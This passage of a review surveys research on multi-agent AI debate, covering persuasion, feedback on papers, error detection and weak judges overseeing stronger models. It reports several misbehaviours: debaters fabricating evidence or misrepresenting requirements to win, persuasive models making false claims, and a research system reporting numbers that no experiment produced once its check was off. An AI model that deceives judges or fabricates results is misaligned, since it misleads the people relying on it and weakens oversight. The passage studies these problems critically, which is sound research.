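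A complete ban on conceding could also make the argument worse. The strong objection to the bus lane begins by accepting that buses are faster, which makes the rest more credible. A debater that had to deny every opposing point would waste space disputing a correct figure. A better rule would let the debater accept particular facts but forbid it from abandoning its conclusion.

### When both sides expect to win

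In an explicit contest, debaters become more confident instead of giving in. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates on policy questions among ten models. After each of three speeches, every debater privately estimated its chance of winning. Because only one side could win each debate, well-calibrated estimates should average 50 per cent.

Debaters' average confidence that they would win rose from 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches, which they wrote without seeing their opponent's case, to 83.3 per cent after the closing ones. In 61.7 per cent of debates, both sides ended at least 75 per cent confident of winning. Confidence also rose when a model debated a copy of itself, from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent, so differences in opponents' strength or in how easy each side was to argue cannot explain the increase. When the prompt stated that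 the chance of winning was exactly 50 per cent, confidence started at that level and rose to 57.1 per cent.

People show some of this too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study of college debaters whose confidence averaged 65 per cent, though individuals varied far more than the models did.

Debaters' rising confidence is well measured, but its effect on their arguments is less clear. A debater that grows more confident after a rebuttal may have missed the opponent's best point, in which case it is unlikely to answer it. But a confident debater can still argue well, and the debaters were estimating their chance of winning, not the soundness of their case. At a minimum, a debater's confidence is not a good reason for a human editor to stop revising its argument.

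### Why persuasive models can still argue badly

Recent models are better than expert debaters at changing readers' opinions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the ten British policy positions they expected to argue best, spent about eight hours researching them and could earn bonuses for success. Members of the public rated their agreement with one position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a debater or a model, and then rated their agreement again.

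The human debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat about an unrelated topic. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and they outperformed human persuaders on all ten positions. Among people who had at first opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Models can therefore argue fluently and effectively for a position that somebody else has chosen.

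Much of the models' advantage seems to come from writing more. The models wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. After more coaching, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers limited the model to human message lengths and writing speeds. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims the model made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

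Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75 per cent. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary the number of claims separately from length and speed, so they can't say exactly why more claims persuade. Readers might add up the claims, find the one that matters to them, or treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

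None of these explanations requires a sound argument. A model could give the council a dozen facts about congestion, parking and shop closures, some of them false, without discussing whether drivers lose more time than passengers gain. The experiment had no opponent to expose a false claim or point out that the model had avoided the question. The researchers also measured how far readers moved towards a position, but a counterposition should be one that people who already hold it would recognise as theirs.

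Debate coaches' judgement is more relevant to argument quality than the public's, because coaches are better able to notice an evaded point. Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) report in *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* that expert debate coaches preferred the arguments, evidence and cases that the paper's program, DeepDebater, constructed. But coaches know what wins competitions, which is not always what is true, and models in competitive debate can fabricate evidence.

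### Borrowing the methods of expert debaters

Ozaki and colleagues tried to improve counter-arguments by describing how experts prepare them. The full method has three steps:

1. List the premises behind the claim, both stated and unstated.
2. Choose one to attack, using criteria for a critical premise that the researchers wrote with debate experts.
3. Write a counter-argument against that premise.

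The researchers tested the method with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B on 100 debate topics. One version used a separate call for each step, and another put all the instructions in a single prompt. They compared both versions with a plain request for a counter-argument and with simpler methods that considered only stated premises. GPT-4o ranked the results.

In the single-prompt version, the full method was among the top-ranked for overall strength 65 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for the plain request. The gap was wider for attacking a critical premise, at 70 per cent against 55. An instruction to attack a stated premise, without the experts' criteria, did worse than the plain request, at 36 per cent for overall strength.

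Splitting the work into separate calls removed the benefit. The plain request was then among the top-ranked for overall strength 76 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for the full method. In a smaller sample of 40 that debate experts also ranked, the figures were 81 per cent for the plain request and 70 per cent for the full method. Ozaki and colleagues think that a model that has to commit to one premise often picks a poor one or invents one, and the next call builds on the mistake.

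The gain from the single prompt is promising but uncertain, because GPT-4o was judging arguments it had partly written itself, and its rankings agreed only weakly with the experts' (about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). The experts agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.30 to 0.36. This may be partly because there is often no single best premise to attack.

### Controlling how hard the debaters fight

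Another approach is to adjust the level of conflict. In *SocraSynth* (Chang, 2024), two models defend opposite sides, and a number called contentiousness sets how combative they are. It starts at 0.9, and the program divides it by 1.2 before each round of rebuttals, giving 0.75, then 0.63. The rebuttals end when the number falls to 0.1 or below, after at most twelve rounds, or earlier if a model that scores the arguments finds that they are getting worse. Both debaters then write closing remarks.

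Chang illustrates the settings with GPT-4's arguments about gene editing. At 0.9, the model stressed the risks and wrote that the technology "should NOT be allowed". At 0.5, it gave equal weight to benefits and risks. At 0, it fully supported gene editing, calling it a "groundbreaking advance". The setting therefore changed the conclusion as well as the tone. This could suit a debate meant to end in a joint recommendation, but a writer who wants a counterposition would do better to take it from the early rounds, before the debater is instructed to give it up.

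According to Chang, arguing from opposite sides counters the models' biases, and two debaters are extremely unlikely to accept the same false premise. Chang supports the first claim with case studies but no controlled comparison. The second claim is hard to reconcile with later findings that models, including those from different companies, often make the same mistakes.

### What each debater gets to read

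The order in which debaters see each other's messages also matters. Zargari Marandi (2026), in *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, compared four arrangements while keeping the models, prompts and topics the same. Three models, two of them very small, discussed how 20 world events related to American inflation and gave numerical forecasts. Each arrangement had 100 matched runs, five per event, and each run had two rounds.

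In the first arrangement, debaters took turns and saw what others had written earlier in the same round. In the second, they saw only messages from the previous round. The third worked like the second, but a judge model ranked the debaters after the first round and the lowest-ranked one did not speak in the next. In the fourth, no debater saw the others' messages.

Debaters that saw messages from the same round referred to each other most often. The difference was statistically significant compared with debates that silenced a debater, but not compared with debates where debaters saw only the previous round. Silencing a debater made the forecasts converge most. The other two forms of debate did not produce significantly more convergence than no interaction. Debaters that worked alone used the most varied vocabulary, and all three forms of debate reduced this variety by a similar amount.

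These measures are crude guides to argument quality, and they come from debaters who had no assigned sides. The count of references included any message that named another debater and contained a word such as "agree" or "disagree", so an empty concession counted as much as a careful rebuttal. Some of the convergence may also be an artefact, because removing one forecaster can bring the remaining forecasts closer together even if nobody was persuaded.

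Even so, the results suggest that a strong counterposition is more likely if each side writes its opening case alone, to keep the arguments varied, and only then sees and answers the other's latest message. Silencing the lowest-ranked debater would be risky, because a judge that shares the majority's default view might rank the lone opponent last.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Human groups have long appointed a devil's advocate, a member who argues against the favoured option whatever they really think. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether this works as well as sincere dissent. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, about how much compensation to award in a case. Participants read arguments that seemed to come from three other people, but the researchers had written them in advance.

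Each participant learned that two of the others also favoured low compensation. The third person either agreed, sincerely favoured high compensation, or argued for high compensation because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical arguments, so any difference in their effect had to come from what participants knew about the speaker. Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers separated original thoughts from those that repeated the case material or other people's comments.

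Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, note that in their earlier comparison, the devil's advocate mainly led people to find more support for what they already thought. They then measured the number and quality of the solutions people proposed in a new experiment. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate really held the assigned view, some knew that the advocate held the opposite view, and some did not know the advocate's real view. The sincere dissenter did better than the devil's advocate in all three conditions.

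Even a devil's advocate who was known to believe the assigned view did worse. Assigning the role seems to have weakened its effect, perhaps because listeners could treat the arguments as part of an exercise. Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking in a way that role-play does not.

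Assigned dissent can still be useful, and its form matters. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, who criticises the plan, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which people develop a rival plan from opposing assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish. This suggests asking a model to criticise a draft and asking it to write the opposing case may have different benefits.

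Experiments on people are weak evidence of how one model responds to another, but they are directly relevant to how people respond to a model's counterposition. Readers who know that a program assigned the side may use the text mainly to practise their replies. Choosing a model that holds the counterposition by default might not help, because Nemeth's sincere dissenters had no better arguments than the devil's advocates, and differed only in how their audience regarded them. The council could instead ask residents who oppose the bus lane to correct the model's draft and sign it. These residents could also say whether the draft makes the case they would have made.

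## Does debate produce better written work?

Residents who oppose the bus lane could judge whether a draft makes their case, but not whether debate produced a better draft than a single model call would have. That requires someone to compare two texts on the same subject, and the result can depend heavily on who compares them and on the texts' length and layout.

### Why written work is hard to score

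A researcher can check a debate's numerical answer against an answer key, however long the explanation is, but a briefing has no answer key. Suppose a single pass gives the council 400 words of plain text, and a debate gives it 1,200 words with headings and recommendations. If councillors prefer the longer briefing, they may have noticed better arguments, or they may like headings and take length as a sign of effort. Hackenburg and colleagues' models seem to have gained much of their advantage in persuasion by writing more.

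The choice of rater matters too. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models each reviewed the same five AI-written research papers twice. Gemini 4 Argon gave overall scores of 5 or 6 out of 10, averaging 5.4, while Muse Wonder gave scores from 3 to 5, averaging 4.1. Both rated the papers well for correctness and poorly for clarity. But with a pass mark of 5, all of Gemini's reviews would be passes and at least half of Muse Wonder's would be fails.

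When researchers only want to know which of two texts is better, a rater that is always stricter than the others does little harm, because it marks both texts down. It is a bigger problem when raters disagree about which text is better.

### What authors thought of reports on their own papers

The best-controlled evidence, from *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026), is against debate. Havranek and Irsova built two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, that write feedback on research papers. They expected both to beat a single pass by a frontier model, one of the most capable available.

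In a study of 44 economics meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier studies), researchers each ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful they were for improving it. One report came from each of the two debate tools and one from the single pass. The researchers did not know which was which, and all the reports had the same length and template. Havranek and Irsova had registered their plan in advance, so they could not switch to a more favorable measure after seeing the results.

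On average, the authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above mad-research (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). Neither interval includes zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the true preference over paper-workshop could be quite small. If every author had ranked the single pass first and they had split evenly over the other two, both gaps would have been 1.5 places, so a fair number of authors evidently preferred a debate report to the single pass.

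Debate lost to the single pass even though Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens. On questions with definite answers, by contrast, debate had usually done about as well as a vote given equal compute.

The common length and template stopped the debate tools from winning by writing more, but could also have hidden a real benefit. If a debate finds twelve problems and the template has room for six, the author never sees the other six. The experiment also tested only two tools from one team, so a different kind of debate might have done better.

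Havranek and Irsova measured how useful authors found the reports, not whether the reports improved the papers. An author may like a report because its advice is easy to follow, and dislike one that points out a serious flaw. The papers were already finished, so the more obvious problems were probably gone. All of them were economics meta-analyses, and Havranek and Irsova limit their conclusion to such papers. They treat whether AI should referee papers as a separate question.

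### Debate before the writing starts

Other researchers have reported gains from debate, sometimes by using it earlier, to decide what a text should say. *Debate-to-Write* (Hu, Chan and colleagues, 2024) does this for essays that argue against a given proposition. If the proposition is that all museums should be free, the debaters might play a museum employee worried about budget cuts, an art collector worried about crowds and a taxpayer worried about the cost. A critic model takes the opposing view and attacks the debaters' proposals. Once the debaters agree, a model turns the discussion into a plan and then an essay.

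Three people compared essays on 30 topics, all written by the now outdated GPT-3.5. They ranked the debate essay first for overall quality 66.7 per cent of the time, with ties allowed, compared with 39.1 per cent for essays the model planned without a debate and 36.8 per cent for essays from a single prompt. For persuasiveness, the debate essay's lead over the one planned without a debate was much smaller, at 51.7 per cent to 48.3 per cent.

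A debate with several rounds takes many more model calls than a plan and a draft, so the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation. Hu and colleagues also tested a version without the personas, but it still used debate, so comparing it with the full system could not show what debate contributed. Their closest test of debate itself compared this version, which a GPT-based rater scored 3.75 on average, with the planned essays, which averaged 3.48. But the same rater gave 4.14 to Americano, an earlier method that builds an argument in stages without debate, and only 3.91 to the full debate system. The human judges did not rate Americano's essays. Writing in several steps may therefore have helped more than the debate did.

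Debate seemed to make the essays more varied. When each method produced seven essays on the same proposition, the overlap between the essays' viewpoints scored 73.8 with a single prompt, 71.7 with debate but no personas, and 70.7 with debate and personas. Debate had reduced variety in creative writing, but that comparison was with voting, not a single prompt.

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) describes a system that plans experiments, runs them and writes a paper about the results. Before the experiments, an "innovator", a "pragmatist" and a "contrarian" debate which hypotheses to test. Afterwards, an "optimist", a "skeptic" and a "methodologist" debate what the results mean. Another model combines each debate into a single document for the next stage.

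The researchers removed one part of the system at a time to measure its contribution, and kept the best of three papers on each of ten topics. The complete system averaged 5.62 out of 10, and the version without debate averaged 4.25. Without debate, the number of papers that scored at least 5 fell from three to one. Since the complete system's other seven papers scored below 5, its top three must have averaged more than 7, so a few papers may account for much of the difference.

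This is a better test of debate than Hu and colleagues' because the rest of the system stayed the same. But removing the debates also removed their model calls, and the researchers did not give those calls to another method. In a separate test on the same topics, single runs of the complete system without human help averaged 4.03 over the eight valid papers, slightly less than the 4.25 for the best of three runs without debate. Using extra calls to run the system three times without debate and keep the best paper may therefore improve the paper about as much as debating. However, selecting papers by their scores raises the average, and a user would need a reliable way to recognise the best one.

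The improvement is also weak evidence that debate produces better prose. These debates changed which experiments the system ran and what it concluded from them, and better experiments can improve a paper without improving its writing.

### Debate over feedback on a draft

Debate can also filter criticism before it reaches a writer. In *DIAGPaper* (Zou, Ansari and colleagues, 2026), several reviewer models look for weaknesses in a research paper, each using a different criterion. A model playing the paper's author then challenges every criticism with evidence from the text, for up to three rounds. The program drops criticisms with too little support and ranks the rest by how much they are likely to matter. For one paper on models of antibodies, twelve reviewers raised 36 weaknesses, and 14 remained after the debate.

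The researchers compared the final list with weaknesses that human reviewers had found and that area chairs, who oversee reviewing at conferences, had judged valid. Their measure, F1, combines the share of the system's criticisms that match a human one with the share of human criticisms that the system finds. DIAGPaper scored 50.23 and GPT-4o alone scored 46.24. Without the author's challenges, DIAGPaper scored 45.19, below GPT-4o alone.

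But removing the challenges also removed the filter on weak criticisms. A single model that read each criticism once and discarded the weak ones might have done just as well, but Zou and colleagues didn't test such a variant. The budgets were also unequal, since the system takes longer to run, as they acknowledge.

Human reviewers miss things, so a criticism that matches none of their reviews can still be valid. Three doctoral students therefore judged 50 unmatched criticisms from five systems. They found 88.9 per cent of DIAGPaper's criticisms valid, compared with 71.4 per cent of GPT-4o's, but Reviewer2, which has only one reviewer model, also reached 88.9 per cent. They thought authors could realistically act on 67.8 per cent of DIAGPaper's criticisms and 85.7 per cent of GPT-4o's. These percentages are very rough, because each system had only about ten criticisms. Still, DIAGPaper's most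 common fault was demanding too much, such as large extra experiments, and authors might well find its reports less useful for that reason, even if the criticisms are valid.

*Discuss More, Comment Less* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether feedback from a debate leads to better papers. Six copies of GLM-5.2 review a draft in different roles, such as academic expert or industry manager. They comment separately, criticise each other's comments and then revise or withdraw their own. After a weighted vote, another model combines the remaining comments into a short report, and the system that wrote the draft then revises the draft.

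The researchers had two writing systems, ARIS and PaperOrchestra, each draft and revise 40 papers. Three model judges compared the papers revised after the debate with those revised after feedback from GLM-5.2 alone. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because models may favour whichever text comes first. The table gives the percentage of papers for which each judge preferred each version overall. The rest were ties.

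| Judge | ARIS, single model | ARIS, debate | PaperOrchestra, single model | PaperOrchestra, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 50.0 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 55.0 |

Debate was ahead in two of the six comparisons and the single model in three. Debate gave the writers about four comments per paper, while the single model gave 15 to 18. Busy writers might welcome the shorter list, but a single model could also produce one if prompted.

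Zhou and colleagues also tested their system without the discussion. Judges preferred the revised paper to the first draft in 87.5 to 97.5 per cent of cases with discussion and in 82.5 to 95.0 per cent without it. Depending on the judge and writing system, discussion added between 0 and 7.5 percentage points, or at most three papers out of 40. Nearly every revision beat the first draft, which left little room for discussion to make a difference. When judges compared the two revised versions directly, they more often preferred the one with discussion for overall quality. However, that version also used more model calls.

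### Can a model stand in for the reader?

Model judges produced most of the favourable results above, and they are much cheaper than expert readers. Havranek and Irsova tested whether a model would have ranked their reports as the authors did. Gemini would have put paper-workshop first among the three AI reports, but the authors preferred the single pass. If Havranek and Irsova had relied on Gemini alone, they would have reported that debate succeeded.

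Judges tend to favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, so a common precaution is to choose a judge from an unrelated family. No model from Gemini's family had written any of the reports, but Gemini still disagreed with the authors.

The disagreement was even wider over human feedback. Authors who remembered the referee report from their journal usually ranked it first and never last. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always ranked the real referee report last, so their rankings were a poor guide to what the authors valued. The authors may have been too generous, because they knew the report came from the journal and had probably already revised their paper in response to it. The AI judges may have preferred the tidy, thorough style that models write in.

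Model judges sometimes favour debate less than people do. In Zhou and colleagues' test, a doctoral researcher and two graduate students compared revisions of six papers. For the writing system ARIS, they preferred the version with debate in 14 of 18 judgements and the version with single-model feedback in two, although none of the three model judges had favoured debate for ARIS. Researchers therefore can't correct model ratings just by taking a few points off debate's score.

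However, this small human test is weak evidence for debate. The three readers agreed with each other barely more than chance (Fleiss' kappa of 0.087, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their agreement with individual model judges ranged from 0.04 to 0.52 on a similar scale, so a model might seem a good substitute for one reader and a poor one for another.

A rater can also miss faults that are invisible in the finished text. AutoResearchClaw normally rejects papers whose numbers do not match its records of the experiments. When Liu and colleagues switched off this check, five out of ten papers scored at least 5, up from three. A manual check found that three of those five contained numbers that no experiment had produced.

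### How to test debate-written prose fairly

If the council wanted to know whether debate would improve its briefings, a fair test would compare debate with other methods that use the same number of tokens, such as one call with more time to reason, several independent drafts from which a model picks the best, or a draft with one round of critique and revision. All the methods should use the same model and documents, and the token count should include the tokens debaters use to read each other's messages.

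Isolating the effect of the exchange requires another version, in which models with the same roles write as many messages as the debaters but never see each other's. If the debate briefings are better than the ones produced this way, the exchange probably helped. If they are better only than briefings written in a single pass, the roles or the extra drafts could be responsible.

All the briefings should have the same length and layout, as in Havranek and Irsova's experiment. To check whether the length limit excludes useful material, the researchers could run a separate comparison without it and report both results. They should also put equal effort into improving every method's prompts, using proposals that are not in the final test. Otherwise, debate may win because its prompts were tuned more carefully.

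The councillors who use the briefings should rank them without knowing which method produced each one. Residents on each side could judge whether a briefing states their view fairly and answers the other side's actual claims. Readers should get the briefings in random order, and at least two people should read each one so that researchers can measure how much readers disagree. If a model judge ranks a sample much as the readers do, it could then rank more briefings.

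An overall ranking doesn't explain why one text is better. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a more detailed method to assess reviews of papers from Nature-family journals, with 45 expert scientists judging each review comment separately for correctness, significance and sufficient evidence. A comment counts as significant if acting on it would improve the paper, even if the paper would be valid without the change. The council could judge each point in a briefing the same way. To evaluate feedback on a draft, researchers could also have writers revise the draft, then ask other readers to compare the revisions without knowing which feedback each writer received.

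The test would need to be fairly large. With 44 papers, Havranek and Irsova's estimate for mad-research was uncertain by about 0.34 ranking places either way. This uncertainty is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of papers, so reducing it to 0.2 places would take about 44 × (0.34/0.2)², or 127 papers.

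## When do opposing arguments bring a verdict closer to the evidence, and when do they mislead?

When a judge decides whether a claim is true or a text contains an error, researchers can measure whether opposing arguments bring the verdict closer to the truth.

### What an argument can add

Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the council's briefing contains an error, or odds of 3 to 7. By Bayes' rule, a new message changes these odds according to how much more likely the message is if the briefing contains an error than if it doesn't.

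A critic that has to attack every text might write "These figures do not stand up to scrutiny" about all of them. That message is equally likely whether the text is right or wrong, so the judge should keep its estimate of the chance of an error at 30 per cent. A better critic might point out that the briefing's figure of 12 per cent appears nowhere in the source table, which the judge can check. The writer may have calculated the figure correctly from other data, so the objection doesn't prove an error. But if such an objection is four times as likely when the text is wrong as when it is right, the odds of an error rise from 3 to 7 to 12 to 7, a chance of about 63 per cent.

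The defender might then produce a calculation that leads to the figure. If such a reply is half as likely when the text is wrong as when it is right, the odds that the text is wrong fall to 6 to 7, or 46 per cent. Researchers often use the logarithm of the odds, because each message then adds or subtracts a number. On that scale the judge starts at −0.85 and the objection adds 1.39, giving 0.54, or 63 per cent as before.

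An empty attack misleads a judge that mistakes it for evidence. If the judge gave the first critic's stock phrase the same weight as the second critic's objection, it would put the chance that each text is wrong at 63 per cent and reject them all. If 30 of 100 such texts are wrong, it would make 70 mistakes by rejecting the correct ones, compared with 30 for a judge that ignored the critic and accepted everything.

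### Debate as cheap talk

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, revised for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, uses the same arithmetic to explain why debates go wrong. In its model, the judge starts with the debaters' first answers and reasons, and each later message adds to the log-odds. Debate helps only if those later messages give the judge new information about the right answer.

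In a competitive debate, each debater's payoff is the probability that the judge chooses its side. Debaters face no penalty for sending messages, even false ones, so economists call this cheap talk. Such games can have a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the messages carry no information. This is stable because neither debater gains by being informative if the judge ignores them both, and the judge is right to ignore messages that don't depend on the truth.

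The paper's theorem is about the judge's error rate in the worst equilibrium, where competitive debate leaves it unchanged. A perfectly rational judge can always disregard the transcript, so debate can't raise its error rate. But debate isn't guaranteed to lower it either, because the debaters may babble, giving arguments that carry no information about the right answer.

Debaters that seek consensus can also discard useful disagreement, because the model assumes that their discussion keeps only what both accept. In the bus-lane example, one debater might notice that the fall is 7.5 per cent while the other defends 12, and they might settle on "journeys became shorter", which is true but hides the error. A rational judge can't become more accurate by losing information, and it becomes less accurate if the discarded disagreement would have changed its verdict.

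The researchers propose a third protocol, ColMAD (collaborative multi-agent debate). In their theoretical model, each debater's reward is the amount of information its message adds about the right answer. A rational judge then does at least as well as it would without debate, and better if the messages add useful information.

Prompts take the place of these payoffs in practice. ColMAD still assigns one debater to argue that a text has an error and the other to argue that it has none. Each debater has to:

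- propose two to four tests that could settle the question, and apply them to both sides
- quote the requirements or evidence that its claims depend on
- state the opponent's strongest correct point, and either accept it or explain its limits
- name one way in which its own argument could be wrong, and give its confidence.

A program checks that the quotations match the source. The two models debate only if their first answers differ. Otherwise their shared answer stands, so ColMAD can't correct an error that both models miss.

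### How the three protocols did at finding errors

ColMAD's developers tested it on older GPT-4 responses to three tasks: writing a mathematics problem to a specification, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question is answerable. Each task had 140 responses, and 62 to 63 per cent contained an error.

They first calculated how many of the better model's errors would disappear if two models were paired and somebody always chose the right answer when either had it. The reduction ranged from 18 to 77 per cent, depending on the models and the task. On yes-or-no questions, replacing the weaker model with a coin toss would give a reduction of about 50 per cent, because the coin would be right about half the time. The results are therefore weaker evidence of great untapped potential than the researchers suggest.

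The table shows average F2 scores on the three tasks. F2 is a version of F1, the measure used for DIAGPaper, that gives more weight to finding every real error than to avoiding false alarms. The first model in each pair was also the judge.

| Debaters | Better single model | Competitive | Consensus | ColMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 82.2 | 56.4 | 85.0 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 82.2 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 86.2 |
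| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Small | 82.2 | 34.0 | 75.0 | 79.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 81.7 | 63.6 | 78.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 82.2 | 24.9 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 81.6 | 84.7 |

Competitive debate scored below the better single model in all six cases, by 2 to 57 points. ColMAD beat that model in four of them, by half a point to four points. When the researchers repeated the first four pairings ten times with more randomness in the models' answers, ColMAD led the consensus method by only 0.6 to 2.6 points and competitive debate by 12 to 37. ColMAD therefore seems to outscore competitive debate mostly because it avoids the drop in score that competitive debate causes, and the consensus method avoids that drop too.

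With about the same number of tokens, ColMAD also beat a vote over 14 answers from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama, so computing power doesn't explain the results. But its advantage depended on using different models. When both debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, ColMAD averaged 80.9, slightly below the 82.2 that GPT-4o-mini scored alone.

The results show that ColMAD misses far fewer errors than competitive debate does, but they are weak evidence that it can tell good texts from bad ones. Most of the responses contained errors, so a checker that reported an error in every one would have had an average F2 of about 89, higher than any ColMAD score in the table. Its F1 would have been about 77, and only one of the six ColMAD pairs scored higher, at 78.0.

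The transcripts help explain the losses. Competitive debaters misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, such as that a response was "fundamentally flawed". An independent rater checked the debaters' claims about disputed responses, and found that competitive debate had the largest share of claims contradicted by the evidence, while ColMAD had the largest share supported by it. Debaters who sought consensus mostly repeated each other, and which side gave way had little to do with which side was right.

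In a separate test on school mathematics with two small models, competitive debate got worse with more rounds, scoring 88.4 per cent with four model calls and 47.4 per cent with eight. ColMAD stayed at about 90 per cent, close to the better model's score without debate.

### Why competition does not have to fail

The theorem about competitive debate describes only a worst case, as its authors acknowledge, so it does not show that competition must fail. The comparison is also uneven, because the model assumes the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for the other two protocols. In its best equilibrium, competitive debate could also give the judge useful information.

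The proof puts no limit on how well a debater can argue for a false answer, but real debaters are limited. If the table gives 40 and 37 minutes, the debater attacking the 12 per cent figure can show a correct division, and its opponent can't produce an equally good one for 12. The exchange can therefore inform a judge that does the division itself, even though both debaters argue only to win.

The theorem also doesn't explain the losses in the table. A perfectly rational judge would have ignored worthless messages and kept its original accuracy, so scores as low as 24.9 are possible only if empty or false arguments can mislead the judge. The first two rows suggest how much this matters. With the same two debaters, competitive debate scored 56.4 when GPT-4o-mini was the judge and 80.2 when Llama was.

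The design of the competitive debates also lowered their scores. The models debated every response, so even when both had correctly found an error, one had to argue that there was none. Skipping the debate when the models agreed improved the competitive scores, though they remained below ColMAD's for every pair of models.

### A critic that the judge can check

Objections can also arise without competition. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model, the proposer, answered a programming problem or a logic puzzle and defended its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, read the answer, decided whether to agree with it, and argued for that view. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only the proposer's defence.

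The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from coloured grids. The judge could see the whole problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no private information. The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, the average of their F1 scores for identifying correct and incorrect answers, which penalises a judge that accepts everything. The table also shows how often judges checked answers themselves in a sample of the cases they got right.

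| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

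The last two differences are not statistically significant. In the three successful pairings, debate mainly lowered the share of wrong answers that judges accepted, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Judges rejected right answers about as often as before.

Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for success. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. An equally good critic may not help. Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common, and that the judge and the critic each classify 70 per cent of them correctly, with independent errors. Both are right in 49 per cent of cases, both are wrong in 9 per cent, and they disagree in the remaining 42 per cent. If the judge can't tell who is right when they disagree, it gets half of those cases right, so its total is 70 per cent, the same as it would score alone.

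The second condition is that the judge must check the critic's objection. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe one success and one failure in *When does debate help a weak judge?*

In the successful case, a program had to build a tree, a branching network that starts from one root, with n points and subtree sizes that add up to a given total s. A point's subtree is the point itself and everything below it. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n. Without a critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic objected that the smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other points hang directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n points and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one. With three points, the minimum is 5, but the program would accept a total of 3. The judge derived the minimum again, tried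 this input and correctly rejected the program.

In the failed case, the program worked for every n from 1 upwards but gave the wrong output for n = 0, as the critic pointed out. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program handled n = 0 as a special case, and confidently dismissed the objection. The code contained no such case, and the judge could have found the error by following a few lines of it.

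These two conditions are plausible, but five pairings can't establish them as a general rule. Both conditions failed in each unsuccessful pairing, so the experiment can't show which matters more. The successful pairings also had the most capable models, so general ability might explain the difference. Part of the gain came from a weak baseline. With a simpler prompt for the judge, consultancy improved and the first Qwen pairing's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues consider the lower figure more reliable.

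In the successful pairings, judges scored within three points of the critic's classifications. Anyone interested only in accuracy could therefore skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. A judge is more useful when people have reason to distrust the critic, but the critics in this experiment always argued for their own conclusions.

In the successful pairings, judges that read only the proposer's answer and the critic's first message gave the same verdict as judges that read the full debate in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, so the rest of the exchange added little. The result is therefore better evidence for one independent critique than for debate. Later rounds might still be useful for training models, which the researchers did not test.

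### When the judge cannot see the source

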